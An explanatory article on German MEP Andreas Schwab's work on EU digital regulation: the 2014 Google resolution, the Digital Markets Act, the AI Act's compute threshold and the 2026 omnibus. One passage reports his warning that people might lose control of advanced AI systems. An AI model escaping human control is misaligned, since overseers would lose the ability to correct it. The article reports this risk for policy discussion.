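# Andreas Schwab on the EU AI Act and the regulation of digital markets

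## Schwab's career, the 2014 Google resolution and the Digital Markets Act

Andreas Schwab is a German lawyer and politician who has sat in the European Parliament since 2004. His party, Germany's Christian Democratic Union (CDU), belongs to the centre-right EPP Group, the largest in the Parliament. He specialises in the internal market, the EU's attempt to have one set of trading rules for all its member states, and for more than a decade much of his work has dealt with the market power of companies such as Google. He is best known for the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 regulation that sets conduct rules in advance for the largest digital platforms. He drafted the Parliament's position on the DMA and led its negotiators. He has also taken public positions on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems and models, but he did not negotiate that law for his group.

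Born in Rottweil in 1973, Schwab studied in Freiburg, Paris and Wales. He leads the EPP Group's work in the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) as its coordinator. The biography published with one of his articles credits him with pushing four earlier laws through Parliament: the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a directive on network and information security, the 2014 directive on damages claims by victims of antitrust violations, and ECN+, a 2018 directive that strengthened national competition authorities. Such biographies tend to overstate their subject's role. Still, two of the four laws were meant to make competition law work better, so he already knew competition law well when he argued that it was not enough.

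Three institutions make EU laws of this kind. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The elected Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, must then adopt it jointly, as the law firm network CMS explains in *European Parliament's 'Schwab Report' proposes significant changes to DMA*. In Parliament, one committee handles the proposal and appoints a rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's position and leads its negotiations. Other political groups name shadow rapporteurs to follow the work. After votes in the committee and the full Parliament, the rapporteur takes the result into "trilogues", three-way talks with the Council and the Commission.

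A rapporteur writes the first draft of a law and attends the last meeting on it. This gives the rapporteur a lot of influence, but no political group has a majority, so every line needs votes from other groups. A coordinator has less influence over any single law but some influence over nearly all of them, because the coordinators divide the legislative files among the groups.

### The 2014 resolution on search engines

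By November 2014 the Commission had been investigating Google for four years. Twenty competitors had complained that Google displayed its own offers far above theirs, according to DW's *EU googles on* (2014). On 24 November Schwab, von Thun und Hohenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Supporting consumer rights in the digital single market*, put forward a motion on behalf of the EPP Group and the centre-left S&D Group. Ramon Tremosa, a Spanish liberal, was Schwab's public partner in the campaign and had presented the draft with him. However, Tremosa is not among the signatories, and his group, ALDE, did not support the resolution, according to Agence Europe's *Google dossier takes over single market debate* (2014).

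Most of the text dealt with roaming charges, net neutrality, data protection and similar matters, but one paragraph made the news. The version that passed, the European Parliament's *Supporting consumer rights in the digital single market* (2014), does not name Google. In it, members warned that search engines might develop into "gatekeepers" and urged the Commission to enforce competition law decisively. They also asked it to consider proposals for "unbundling" search engines, or separating them from a company's other commercial services, as "one potential long-term means" of doing so.

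Smith (2014) reported in *E.U. ramps up pressure on U.S. net giants* that the resolution passed on 27 November by 384 votes to 174, with 56 abstentions. It was not binding, and only the Commission could propose a law on the matter or, as competition authority, impose a remedy on Google in the case then open.

Schwab himself was not convinced that Google should be broken up. He told DW that "it isn't clear whether that is really a good solution", and he doubted that a break-up would survive in court. He and Tremosa offered milder remedies, including a rotation mechanism that would show Google's commercial services and those of competitors above a certain performance threshold in the same place on the results page, with the same prominence. According to Computerworld's *Breaking up Google just one possible antitrust option, EU lawmakers say*, they compared this to the browser choice screen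 that Microsoft had to show Windows users after an earlier EU case.

Their other idea, a regulation, lasted longer. Schwab said the Commission could propose one if antitrust procedures could not deal with the problem. The two members had in mind something like the existing EU rules on computerised reservation systems, according to Agence Europe's *Google, Tremosa and Schwab propose rotation system*. The Commission proposed the DMA six years later.

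His reasons were the same ones he would give later. In Martens Centre's *Taking on Google*, he said that investigations in new markets take longer than ordinary ones and that "we haven't got the right tools for the digital economy yet". He also thought the Commission was inconsistent, because it treated search engines as critical infrastructure in cybersecurity policy but had not managed to define them as an "essential facility" in competition policy. An essential facility is something competitors cannot do without, and its owner may therefore have to share it. In EU Reporter's *MEPs Schwab and Tremosa on separating internet search engines from commercial activities*, Schwab explained that he wanted search engines treated the same way in both fields.

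Objections came quickly, many of them from the United States. More than a dozen members of Congress wrote to the Parliament. One of them, Bob Goodlatte, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, thought the plan seemed "motivated by politics", according to The Hill's *US lawmakers protest European plan to break up Google*. The US Mission to the EU asked that the search for remedies rest on impartial findings, Dawn reported. CCIA, a computer and communications trade association, called unbundling "extreme and unworkable" and pointed out that the wording could cover any online company with a search function. Some critics had interests of their own. A transparency consultant told Smith that three of the four lawmakers behind one congressional letter had taken nearly $77,000 in campaign donations from Google.

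Europeans objected too. Günther Oettinger, the German commissioner for the digital economy, said a break-up would not happen while he was commissioner. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, wanted to remove the unbundling clause and asked colleagues to respect the independence of the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager. Julia Reda of the Pirate Party saw the resolution as an attempt by Christian Democrats to win German newspaper publishers a new right to payment. Her charge was about motive, since the adopted text contains no request for such a right.

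In an interview carried by Azernews' *Google-bashing not on agenda, EU lawmaker says ahead of vote*, Schwab replied, "We don't want to bash anyone". He said that unbundling was a last resort and one option among several, and that the American alarm was overdone. He was right about the substance of the clause, which only asked the Commission to consider unbundling. His defence against the charge of politicisation was weaker, because he had also told DW that the resolution was meant to put political pressure behind the investigation. Critics disliked exactly this kind of pressure from a parliament on a regulator in the middle of an open case. A general law avoids that problem, since writing general laws is a parliament's job.

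Schwab's second job, as "of counsel" (a standing adviser) at CMS Hasche Sigle, the German firm in the CMS network, also drew questions. The New York Times reported that the firm had represented the German magazine publishers' association, one of the complainants against Google. EU rules allowed members to hold such posts if they disclosed them. According to the summary in LawFuel's *EU Member Wanting Google Breakup Tied to Law Firm With Same Interests*, Schwab answered that he had not discussed the resolution with the firm, that it was "a purely political issue" and that he had respected all transparency rules. The firm said it had no role in the Google case. In an interview in Azernews, Schwab said there was "no conflict of interest whatsoever" and that he had never worked on the case.

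### How the Digital Markets Act works

The Google investigation went on for years after the vote, and its length became the main argument for a new kind of law. In an abuse case, the Commission has to show that a company dominates a market and that a particular practice abuses that dominance, and the company can then challenge the decision in court. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion over its shopping service in June 2017, almost seven years after opening the case. It imposed fines of €4.34 billion over Android in 2018 and €1.49 billion over AdSense in 2019. *Explaining Digital Markets Act* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that an EU court annulled the AdSense fine in 2024 and that the Android fine, cut to €4.1 billion, became final long after the conduct had changed.

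Under the DMA, the Commission instead starts by deciding which companies are gatekeepers. A fixed list of duties then applies to them, without anyone having to prove that they caused harm.

It covers ten types of "core platform service": operating systems, browsers, search engines, virtual assistants, messaging apps, social networks, video-sharing sites, online advertising, cloud computing, and intermediation services such as marketplaces and app stores. Under Article 3 of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), a company that provides one of them is a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the internal market, if the service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and if its position is entrenched or foreseeably will be. Those are matters of judgement, so lawmakers attached numbers to each. The Commission presumes that a company meets the three conditions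 if it has:

- EU turnover of €7.5 billion or more a year for three years running, or an average market value of €75 billion or more in the latest financial year, and the same core platform service in at least three member states;
- at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users of that service in the EU;
- those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

A company that crosses the thresholds has two months to report this to the Commission, which must designate it within 45 working days of receiving the full information. The company may argue that it is an exception, but the Commission can dismiss the argument unless it "manifestly" calls the presumption into question.

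Article 3(8) requires the Commission to designate a company that meets the three conditions even if it does not meet every numerical threshold. The Commission assesses this through a market investigation, looking at factors such as network effects (a service gains value as more people use it), advantages from data, how hard it is for users to switch, and ownership of neighbouring businesses. It must also take foreseeable developments into account. Three or more member states can ask for such an investigation. According to Rijo, the Commission was using this route for cloud infrastructure by August 2026.

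A company designated as a gatekeeper has six months to comply. It needs a user's consent before it combines personal data from one service with data from another. It must let businesses offer lower prices elsewhere and tell their customers about them. It may not use the private data of merchants on its platform to compete against them. It must let people remove preinstalled apps, change default settings and install app stores from other companies, and may restrict this only as far as security strictly requires. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products above similar ones from other companies. This practice was the complaint behind the 2014 resolution, and Article 6(5) addresses it by regulating conduct, without requiring a break-up.

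Fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or 20% if a gatekeeper repeats the same or a similar infringement on the same service within eight years. The Commission can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies.

### From proposal to law, 2020 to 2022

The Commission proposed the DMA on 15 December 2020. Schwab's draft report followed on 1 June 2021 (Schwab 2021, *Contestable and fair markets in the digital sector (Digital Markets Act)*). He wanted the law to cover fewer companies and treat them more firmly. He wrote that the rules should target platforms with an "unquestionable role as gatekeepers", as quoted in MLex's *EU Parliament turns up heat on gatekeepers' digital power in draft changes*. He proposed raising the turnover threshold from €6.5 billion to €10 billion, requiring two core platform services instead of the Commission's one,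 and completing each designation within a month. According to Bird & Bird's *Influential MEP aims to increase the threshold for companies*, the market value threshold would rise from €65 billion to €100 billion.

According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Germany, France and the Netherlands call for a tougher Digital Markets Act* (2021), commentators read the draft as a law aimed at Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft. That reading contributed to a warning from Washington the same month against anti-American policy.

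IMCO replaced Schwab's thresholds with €8 billion and €80 billion in November 2021 and approved the text by 42 votes to 2, with one abstention, according to the European Parliament's press release on the vote, *Digital Markets Act*. The full Parliament adopted its position on 15 December by 642 votes to 8, with 46 abstentions. The official summary of that position, the European Parliament's *Digital Markets Act* (2021), also lists members' additions: web browsers, virtual assistants and connected TV as covered services; interoperability duties for messaging and social networks; and fines of 4% to 20% of turnover.

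In January 2022 Schwab promised to defend the new provisions on acquisitions, advertising and interoperability in the talks with the governments, as IEU Monitoring (2022) reported. Negotiators reached a deal on 24 March 2022, after a trilogue of almost eight hours.

| | Commission proposal, December 2020 | Parliament's position, December 2021 | Final law, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual EU turnover | €6.5 billion | €8 billion | €7.5 billion |
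| Market value | €65 billion | €80 billion | €75 billion |
| Duty to connect with other messaging services | No | Yes | Yes, in stages |
| The same duty for social networks | No | Yes | No, left for later assessment |
| Web browsers and virtual assistants listed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Connected TV listed | No | Yes | No |

Schwab had wanted a turnover threshold €3.5 billion higher than the Commission's and got an increase of €1 billion. He lost the two-service requirement altogether. MLex had observed that this requirement might spare European platforms that offer only travel booking. Booking, the Dutch travel site, became the seventh gatekeeper in May 2024, but probably would not have been designated under Schwab's draft.

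Parliament had more success on what the law covers. A gatekeeper's messaging service must now connect with smaller ones on request and free of charge. Text messages and files between two people come first, followed by group chats within two years of designation and voice and video calls within four. The gatekeeper must preserve its level of encryption throughout. In the European Parliament's *Deal on Digital Markets Act*, Schwab credited Parliament with securing the choice of browsers, search engines and messaging services.

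It is harder to tell how much of this was Schwab's own doing. Marcel Kolaja, the shadow rapporteur of the Greens/EFA group, credited the messaging rule to "our pressure" in Greens/EFA's *European Parliament to give final green light to regulation of digital giants*. In the December plenary, members voted down further amendments on interoperability, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs adopt Andreas Schwab’s report on DMA*. It seems that Schwab built the majority and carried its text into the trilogue, but that several of the best-known additions were joint work. The 4% minimum fine was dropped, and 20% became the ceiling for repeat offenders only.

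Parliament approved the deal on 5 July 2022 by 588 votes to 11, with 31 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves agreement on DSA-DMA digital package* reported. The Council approved it on 18 July, and the law entered into force on 1 November, according to European Sources Online.

### The argument over rules set in advance

Schwab defends the DMA as a conservative law. In the EPP Group's *Game over for unfair practices of Google, Amazon & Co* (2021), he tied it to the "social market economy", the German doctrine that the state writes the rules of competition and companies compete within them. In his view, the platforms had begun to write those rules themselves: "The legislator makes the rules, not private companies".

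The best argument for such a law is speed. If a search engine buries a competitor's service, a ruling seven years later does little for a competitor that has already closed. Early experience with the DMA gives this argument some support. Gatekeepers had to comply from 7 March 2024, and about 13 months later, in April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. These decisions came much faster than those in the Google cases, though they don't show that the markets have become more competitive. Another argument concerns the internal market. Article 1 bars member states from adding their own gatekeeper duties to make digital markets fair and contestable, so companies don't face a different version in each country.

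The economic forecasts are less convincing. Cullen International's *Digital Markets Act*, the support study for the Commission's impact assessment, put the possible gain in EU output at between €43.7 billion and €174.5 billion from 2019 to 2029, and the gain to consumers from curbing gatekeeper power at around €13 billion a year. The top of the output range is four times the bottom, and the range is for "unlocking the full potential of the platform economy", which is more than one regulation can achieve.

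Smaller technology firms sided with Schwab. Their association, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, welcomed the committee's text in *Digital Markets Act clears an important hurdle, despite GAFAM lobby efforts* and liked the higher thresholds because they limited the law to large platforms.

By contrast, Portuese (2021), in *The Digital Markets Act*, argued that the line between digital and other markets is arbitrary, since online distribution is only one way of reaching customers. A supermarket also sells its own brands beside its suppliers' and decides which products get the best shelf space. He predicted that special rules for digital markets would deter innovation and hold back the small and medium-sized firms they were supposed to help. He was writing before any of the Act's obligations applied, so this was a forecast, as were the Commission's estimates in the billions.

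The harder objection is that the DMA does not let a company keep a forbidden practice by showing that users gain from it, a defence it can try in an antitrust case. The company can contest its designation, plead security on some points, or ask for a suspension if compliance would endanger its business in the EU. Some useful integration between products will presumably be lost as a result, without anyone having to show that it did harm.

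How much this matters depends on which companies the law covers. A general presumption against certain practices is reasonable for a company that businesses plainly cannot avoid, and the Commission named only six companies in its first round of designations in September 2023. Schwab's high thresholds would have mostly limited the law to such companies. But Article 3(8) lets the Commission also designate companies whose role as gatekeepers is debatable.

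## The AI Act: strict rules for the largest models, lighter ones for small firms

Schwab's draft of the DMA would have put strict duties on a few very large companies and left the rest alone. He later made much the same argument about AI in an article for The European Files, a Brussels policy magazine, calling for tough safety rules for the largest AI models and less regulation for small and medium-sized firms. The AI Act already works partly this way, but most of its duties depend on what an AI system does, regardless of the company's size, so they also apply to many of the firms he wants to spare.

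### Duties by use and duties for models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI systems by what people use them for. The final law bans a few uses outright, including social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour, and AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. High-risk systems are legal but must meet safety requirements before they go on the market, as Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024) explains. They include programs that rank job applicants and AI that serves as a safety part of a machine. The provider must manage risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Most other systems face few duties or none.

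This scheme did not fit a model like the one behind ChatGPT, which has no single use. Parliament therefore added rules for general-purpose models in 2023, and the final law has two levels of them. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge, described both levels in the plenary debate of 12 March 2024 (European Parliament, *Verbatim report of proceedings*, 2024). Fairly simple transparency duties apply to every general-purpose model, and stricter duties apply to powerful models that could affect the whole internal market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs.

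### Schwab's part in the negotiations

IMCO and the civil liberties committee handled the Act together. Their rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Deirdre Clune of Ireland and Axel Voss of Germany negotiated for the EPP Group. Schwab was the group's coordinator in IMCO, so he must have followed the file closely, but there is little public record of his work on it.

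On 11 May 2023 the two committees approved their text of the AI Act by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023), 26 EPP members voted in favour and two, both Swedes, voted against. Schwab was the only EPP member to abstain. His reason is unclear. A month later he told the plenary that the result was an exceptionally good compromise, so his abstention is not good evidence that he opposed the whole law.

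That speech, on 13 June 2023, is his clearest statement from the negotiations. The European Parliament's *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga* (2023) records the debate. Schwab wanted full harmonisation (one set of AI rules for the whole EU) so that the 27 member states would not race against each other. He also didn't want industries such as medical technology to have to follow two sets of rules for the same product. Medical devices already had their own safety law, and he said Parliament's text had avoided the overlap.

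Few people outside Parliament seem to have thought the final law avoided overlap with existing rules. In January 2024, Science Media Center (2024) published a press briefing in which an expert said the Act did not yet fit well with existing law on medical devices, lending and insurance. Two years later, the medical technology association BVMed was still warning against duplicate structures, as E-HEALTH-COM (2026) reported. Schwab, however, was talking about Parliament's version, before negotiations with the governments had begun.

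Schwab spent the rest of his speech on live facial recognition by police in public places. The committees wanted to ban it, and the EPP had asked for separate votes on exceptions. He said that countries with a history of terrorism saw the matter differently and that Parliament should respect this. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, asked him whether it was right to stab his own negotiators in the back. Lagodinsky also pointed to Russia, where police had used facial recognition to find and arrest people for political reasons.

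Schwab replied that total surveillance had to remain illegal. The EPP wanted only two exceptions, for missing children and for terrorism, and had already requested separate votes in committee. Earlier in the debate, his colleague Jeroen Lenaers had also included serious criminals when describing the amendment. Patrick Breyer of the Greens/EFA group thought any such exception would undo the ban, because courts have thousands of people on wanted lists at any time. I find Breyer's point hard to dismiss, since a camera used to find one missing child has to scan every face that passes.

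The EPP lost that vote the next day. Parliament then adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act*. But the governments in the Council also wanted exceptions, and the final law includes roughly those that Parliament had refused Schwab's side. It allows live recognition in narrow cases, including searches for missing people and the prevention of terrorist attacks.

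Schwab did not speak in the final debate in March 2024, where other members set out the EPP's line on innovation and regulation but did not all agree. Clune said that clear rules would help innovation by building trust and giving companies legal certainty. Voss, who was much less enthusiastic, said the Act would suit a leading AI nation, which Europe was not, and warned the EU against becoming the world's parking-ticket office. He said the EPP considered the law sensible only if it was followed by technical standards, quick guidance, better access to training data and a lot of help for small firms. Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and 153 of the 158 EPP members who voted were in favour.

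### The case in The European Files

Schwab gave a much fuller account of his views in *To Support Start-Ups in the EU and Avoid AI Risks*. The article is undated, but he last checked its online sources on 27 November 2024, months after the Act became law.

Schwab begins with the dangers of general-purpose models, citing a warning about increasingly capable AI systems from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just won a Nobel Prize. This is an appeal to authority, but Schwab also argues that because even the developers "don't understand their inner workings", the models can develop dangerous abilities that nobody foresaw. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model performs well, and nobody can tell just by reading those numbers what it will do in a new situation. If that is right, a regulator cannot rely on the design documents. Someone has to test the finished model,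 as the AI Act requires for the largest ones.

Schwab then names two specific risks, that models could make biological weapons easier to obtain and that people might lose control of the systems. He gives each only a few words and no evidence of how likely it is. Still, their mention in print is notable coming from a centre-right specialist in market law. When Benifei opened the 2023 debate, he had presented the Act as an answer to existing rather than future risks.

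Schwab writes that the risks "disproportionately stem from a few big tech companies" that dominate the AI market and are often from outside the EU. If so, Europe can control these risks and help its own firms at the same time, because the strict rules would mostly affect their larger foreign competitors.

He cites nothing for this claim, and it conflates market power with dangerous capability. A dominant company's product can be harmless, and a newcomer's can be dangerous. The only model he names, GPT, came from OpenAI, which was not a gatekeeper under the DMA when he wrote. Market power and dangerous capability are connected because training the most capable models was so expensive that few companies could do it, and most of those were large or had large backers. His argument is sound as long as that remains true.

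Schwab proposes applying advanced safety standards only to the largest and most expensive models. He also calls for a level playing field, in Europe and abroad. He thinks the DMA already covers some of the AI that gatekeepers use, and he wants the EU to enforce its AI rules internationally. To do this, he suggests using the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of global companies to follow EU rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more. He also mentions Europe's position in the chip supply chain.

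The Brussels Effect has few downsides for the EU, but companies can escape it by keeping a product out of Europe or building a separate version. Using the chip supply chain would be far more aggressive and would presumably mean restricting exports of European equipment that chipmakers need. Schwab doesn't say which exports, or what a foreign company would have to do to get them back.

Schwab also wants more investment in AI. Citing the Draghi report, a 2024 study of European competitiveness, he says private investment in AI is seven times higher in the United States than in Europe. He wants money for training and for keeping skilled people, and he supports a "CERN for AI", an idea from the EPP's 2024 election manifesto. CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together because none could afford its machines alone. An AI version could give universities and small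 firms computing power they can't afford on their own. He would open it to research partners from other countries if they complied strictly with EU rules and focused on safety.

Schwab gives no budget, and he doesn't say whether a shared laboratory with a very large computer should also train general-purpose models. It could, but those models would carry the same risks as the American ones. Most of the article favours narrow tools, such as software that detects diseases early, over general-purpose models.

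### What 10^25 operations means in practice

Under the Act, the provider of a model above the compute threshold must evaluate the model, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. Citing the research group Epoch AI, Schwab says that such models cost tens of millions of euros to train, and that the rules therefore spare small firms.

A rough calculation supports him on the cost. The Nvidia H100, a standard training chip when he wrote, can plausibly perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, reaching 10^25 operations would take 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours, which is 29 days on ten thousand chips. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the final training run alone would cost about $14 million. The developer must also pay for staff and earlier experiments, which puts the total beyond what a normal start-up can afford.

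But the number of models above the threshold has grown quickly. GPT-4 was the first, in 2023, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 from 12 developers. The total must be higher by now. Epoch estimates that a model from Mistral, a French company founded only in 2023, is also above the threshold. Reaching it still takes tens of millions in funding, but it is no longer limited to a handful of American giants. It will also cost less with each generation of chips, as 10^25 operations become cheaper to run. The Commission can change the threshold and will probably have to at some point.

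### Three objections

Compute is only a rough proxy for danger. In December 2024, about a month after Schwab checked his sources, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model. DeepSeek says the model used 37 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) for each token, or piece of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter for each token, training took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results close to those of the leading models of the time. Kim van Sparrentak, who negotiated for the Greens/EFA group, had wanted compulsory testing for all large language models, not just the biggest.

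The reply is that regulators need a measure they can apply before a model comes out, and developers know how much computing power they have used. Nobody has an equally simple measure of danger. The threshold also creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. This is a good answer if the Commission uses that power. Otherwise, efficient models will escape the stricter rules, and those are the models that smaller developers can afford.

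A more awkward objection for Schwab is that the duties for high-risk systems still fall on small firms. He praises AI that finds cancer in medical images, but such software will usually count as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside safety check. A start-up with ten employees that sells it has to meet the requirements even if its model is tiny. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who negotiated for her group, said in the 2024 debate that large technology companies would find the remaining bureaucracy easier to bear.

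Defenders of the Act can answer that a missed tumour harms a patient just as much when the supplier is small. The law also requires member states to set up "sandboxes", supervised test environments where companies can try out AI before they sell it, and to open them to small firms and start-ups, according to the European Parliament's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The rules for large models can also help small firms. Many start-ups build their products on someone else's model, which they can't test as thoroughly as its developer can. If the developer has to look for dangerous flaws and document how the model works, the start-up has less to do. Schwab barely uses this argument, though it is probably the best one for his approach.

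Others thought the whole law came from fear. KI Bundesverband (2023), the German AI industry association, said Parliament's text reflected an unfounded and disproportionate fear of a new technology. In the June 2023 debate, Voss said that the Commission had once promised an "ecosystem of excellence" alongside one of trust, but that only the trust part had survived, together with proposals that often came from fear.

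The charge fits some parts of the Act better than others. Employers and banks were already using software to judge people when Parliament debated the law, and such software can discriminate without further technical advances. The rules for the largest models rest on worries about what those models might do, but they apply to far fewer companies. The association became more cautious about rejecting the law. In January 2024, when it seemed the German government might withhold its support, KI Bundesverband (2024) asked whether the Act's failure might do more damage than the Act, because companies would face months of uncertainty. By the final vote, in *Plenary Vote of the EU Parliament on the AI Act* (2024), it was asking for investment on the same scale as the regulation. Schwab's article, published later, calls for both investment and regulation.

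### The omnibus of 2026

The complaints about high-risk duties had an effect before most of them applied. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI omnibus on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to Heuking's *AI Omnibus 2026* (2026).

The omnibus mainly delays the rules. Those for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in the safety parts of regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the dates moved because the standards that should tell companies how to comply were not ready. The omnibus also postpones the duty to watermark AI-generated content until 2 December 2026 and bans "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people.

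The rules for industrial AI also change in substance. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a shift from the AI Act towards each sector's safety rules, above all those for machinery. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, welcomed this because it spares machine makers duplicate checks and paperwork, but wanted the same treatment for medical devices and radio equipment. The law firm SZA concluded that companies had gained time and some relief, but that the Act's basic approach had not changed.

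Kara (2026) warned in *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks* that moving industrial AI out of the Act could fragment the rules and favour established companies over start-ups. That seems plausible for a start-up that sells the same software to several industries, since it may now have to learn different rules for each. A delay also helps a company that has already paid to comply less than one that waited.

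Schwab's own view of the omnibus is unclear. The EPP's position doesn't settle it, and his earlier statements suggest reasons for him both to support and to criticise it. In 2023 he objected to regulating the same product twice, and the relief for machinery is the kind of change he asked for. The delays leave the duties for the largest models unchanged, which seems consistent with his article. But the industry he named in 2023 was medical technology, which, according to Bitkom, did not get the same relief. Separate rules for each industry also fit poorly with his wish for uniform rules, even if each set applies across the whole EU.

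## Applying the Digital Markets Act to AI and cloud services

Schwab's article in The European Files dealt mostly with the dangers of large AI models. At an event in Brussels in January 2025, he turned to competition and urged the Commission to treat both AI and cloud computing (the renting of computing power and storage over the internet) as core platform services under the DMA.

### The case for acting early

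Schwab feared that whoever attracted the most investment would soon control both markets, and that the winners would be American or Chinese. "If we act now the choice remains for the users", he said, according to Corlin's *DMA should urgently apply to cloud and AI, lead lawmaker warns*. At another event that week he gave a reason specific to the cloud, saying that changing provider "is extremely complicated" because the old provider already holds the customer's data and has adapted to the customer's systems.

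For example, a retailer that has run its web shop on Amazon's cloud for years will have built it around Amazon's databases and tools. To leave, the retailer has to copy its data, rewrite parts of its software and retrain its staff. A slightly cheaper competitor isn't worth that trouble, so the provider that wins a customer early will often keep it.

Schwab linked AI and cloud markets because AI services run on the cloud. He conceded that AI, unlike cloud, was "not yet that much part of the gatekeeper services", but he still thought the EU should deal with it early.

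The concession matters because Schwab's argument is stronger for cloud than for AI. A person who dislikes one chatbot can open another within a minute. News that week of DeepSeek, a new competitor from China, also suggested that the AI market was still open. Switching gets harder once an assistant is built into a phone or has stored months of someone's work, and Schwab wanted rules before that happened. But a regulator who acts this early has to predict which companies will become unavoidable, and may be wrong.

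### How the law could reach AI

The DMA's list of core platform services has included cloud computing from the start, but it does not include AI. Kirkwood (2025) reports in *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act?* that a Commission policy brief of September 2024 described two ways the DMA can still apply to AI. If a gatekeeper builds AI into a service that the Commission has already designated, such as the AI answers in Google Search, the duties for that service also cover the AI. Alternatively, an AI product may itself belong to a listed category.

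The most likely category is "virtual assistant", which the DMA defines as software that handles requests or questions and, in response, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. An assistant that books a train ticket seems to fit. It is less clear whether a chatbot that only writes text does, but a chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine. In each case, the provider would still have to meet the conditions for a gatekeeper.

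The remaining option is to add a new category, such as generative AI. To do so, the Commission must first carry out a market investigation and then propose a change in the law, which would presumably take years.

Scholars disagree about whether the new category would be worth the wait. Kirkwood reports that Ayşe Gizem Yaşar of the London School of Economics and her co-authors want it because, without it, a company that offers only generative AI falls outside the DMA however large it becomes. They also point to a gap in Article 5(8), which stops a gatekeeper from making people sign up for one of its services to use another. The rule applies only when both are core platform services, so Google could still tie its Gemini model to a designated service.

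Alba Ribera Martínez, a competition law scholar, would rather enforce the existing rules. She argues that most of the DMA's duties don't suit a stand-alone AI service. The rule against combining personal data without consent would come too late, because by the time a company's model is popular enough to designate, the company has already collected and combined the data. She also expects that some companies would withhold features from Europe. Her point about timing supports Schwab's call to act early, but it also means that designation can't undo a data advantage that a company already has.

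CCIA Europe, the Brussels office of the technology trade association, rejects any AI category. Its head, Daniel Friedlaender, told Corlin that AI is a technology behind many different services, including search engines and social networks, and that a technology cannot be a core platform service. This objection is persuasive against listing AI as such, and perhaps against listing the underlying models. It is much weaker against listing assistants, which people open and use as they would a search engine.

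In the remarks Corlin reported, Schwab did not choose between these routes. His own draft of the DMA required a gatekeeper to offer at least two core platform services, so the law would not have covered a company that offered only a popular chatbot, even if generative AI had been on the list.

### The Commission's review of April 2026

France, Germany and the Netherlands had supported adding AI to the list, but the Commission decided against changing the law for now. The European Commission's *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose* (2026), published on 28 April, concluded that the DMA was working. In the accompanying questions and answers, *DMA Review*, the Commission explained that it was too early to judge many of the duties because they had applied for only about two years.

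The Commission was nonetheless concerned that gatekeepers might favour their own AI services, deny other companies equal access to operating systems, or withhold data that competitors need. It also mentioned AI developers' dependence on the cloud. It promised to assess whether certain AI services should count as virtual assistants. In January 2026 it had already opened two proceedings to specify what Alphabet, Google's parent company, must do, one on access for other companies' AI services and the other on sharing search data.

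Heinz and Batista Cabanas reported in *Two years of DMA* that Schwab said he broadly agreed with the review but thought the framework "should not be seen as static", especially on AI and cloud. This was milder than his appeal of January 2025. When he commented on the review, the Commission was already investigating two cloud providers, so he had got part of what he wanted.

He also dismissed the DMA's critics. Maria Teresa Stecher of CCIA said the Act was costing smaller companies that rely on gatekeepers between €8 billion and €114 billion a year. Schwab replied that worries about unintended consequences were "often overstated" and that the gatekeepers themselves were spreading most of them. CCIA represents four of the seven gatekeepers, and the top of the estimate is 14 times the bottom, which makes it little use for judging the true cost. But Schwab's own argument was that there is little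 evidence of widespread harm so far, and two years is too short to rule out harm if it is too short to measure the law's benefits.

### Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure

Amazon and Microsoft are already gatekeepers for other services and easily meet the DMA's financial thresholds. Their cloud services, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Azure, miss both thresholds for user numbers. *Clouded Judgment*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group, attributes this to how the law counts users. A person who uses an app that runs on AWS is a customer of the app's maker and generally doesn't count as an end user of AWS.

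The Commission therefore had to use Article 3(8), the route for companies below the thresholds. It opened an investigation into each service on 18 November 2025 (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). It also opened a separate inquiry into whether the DMA's duties can deal with unfair practices in the cloud.

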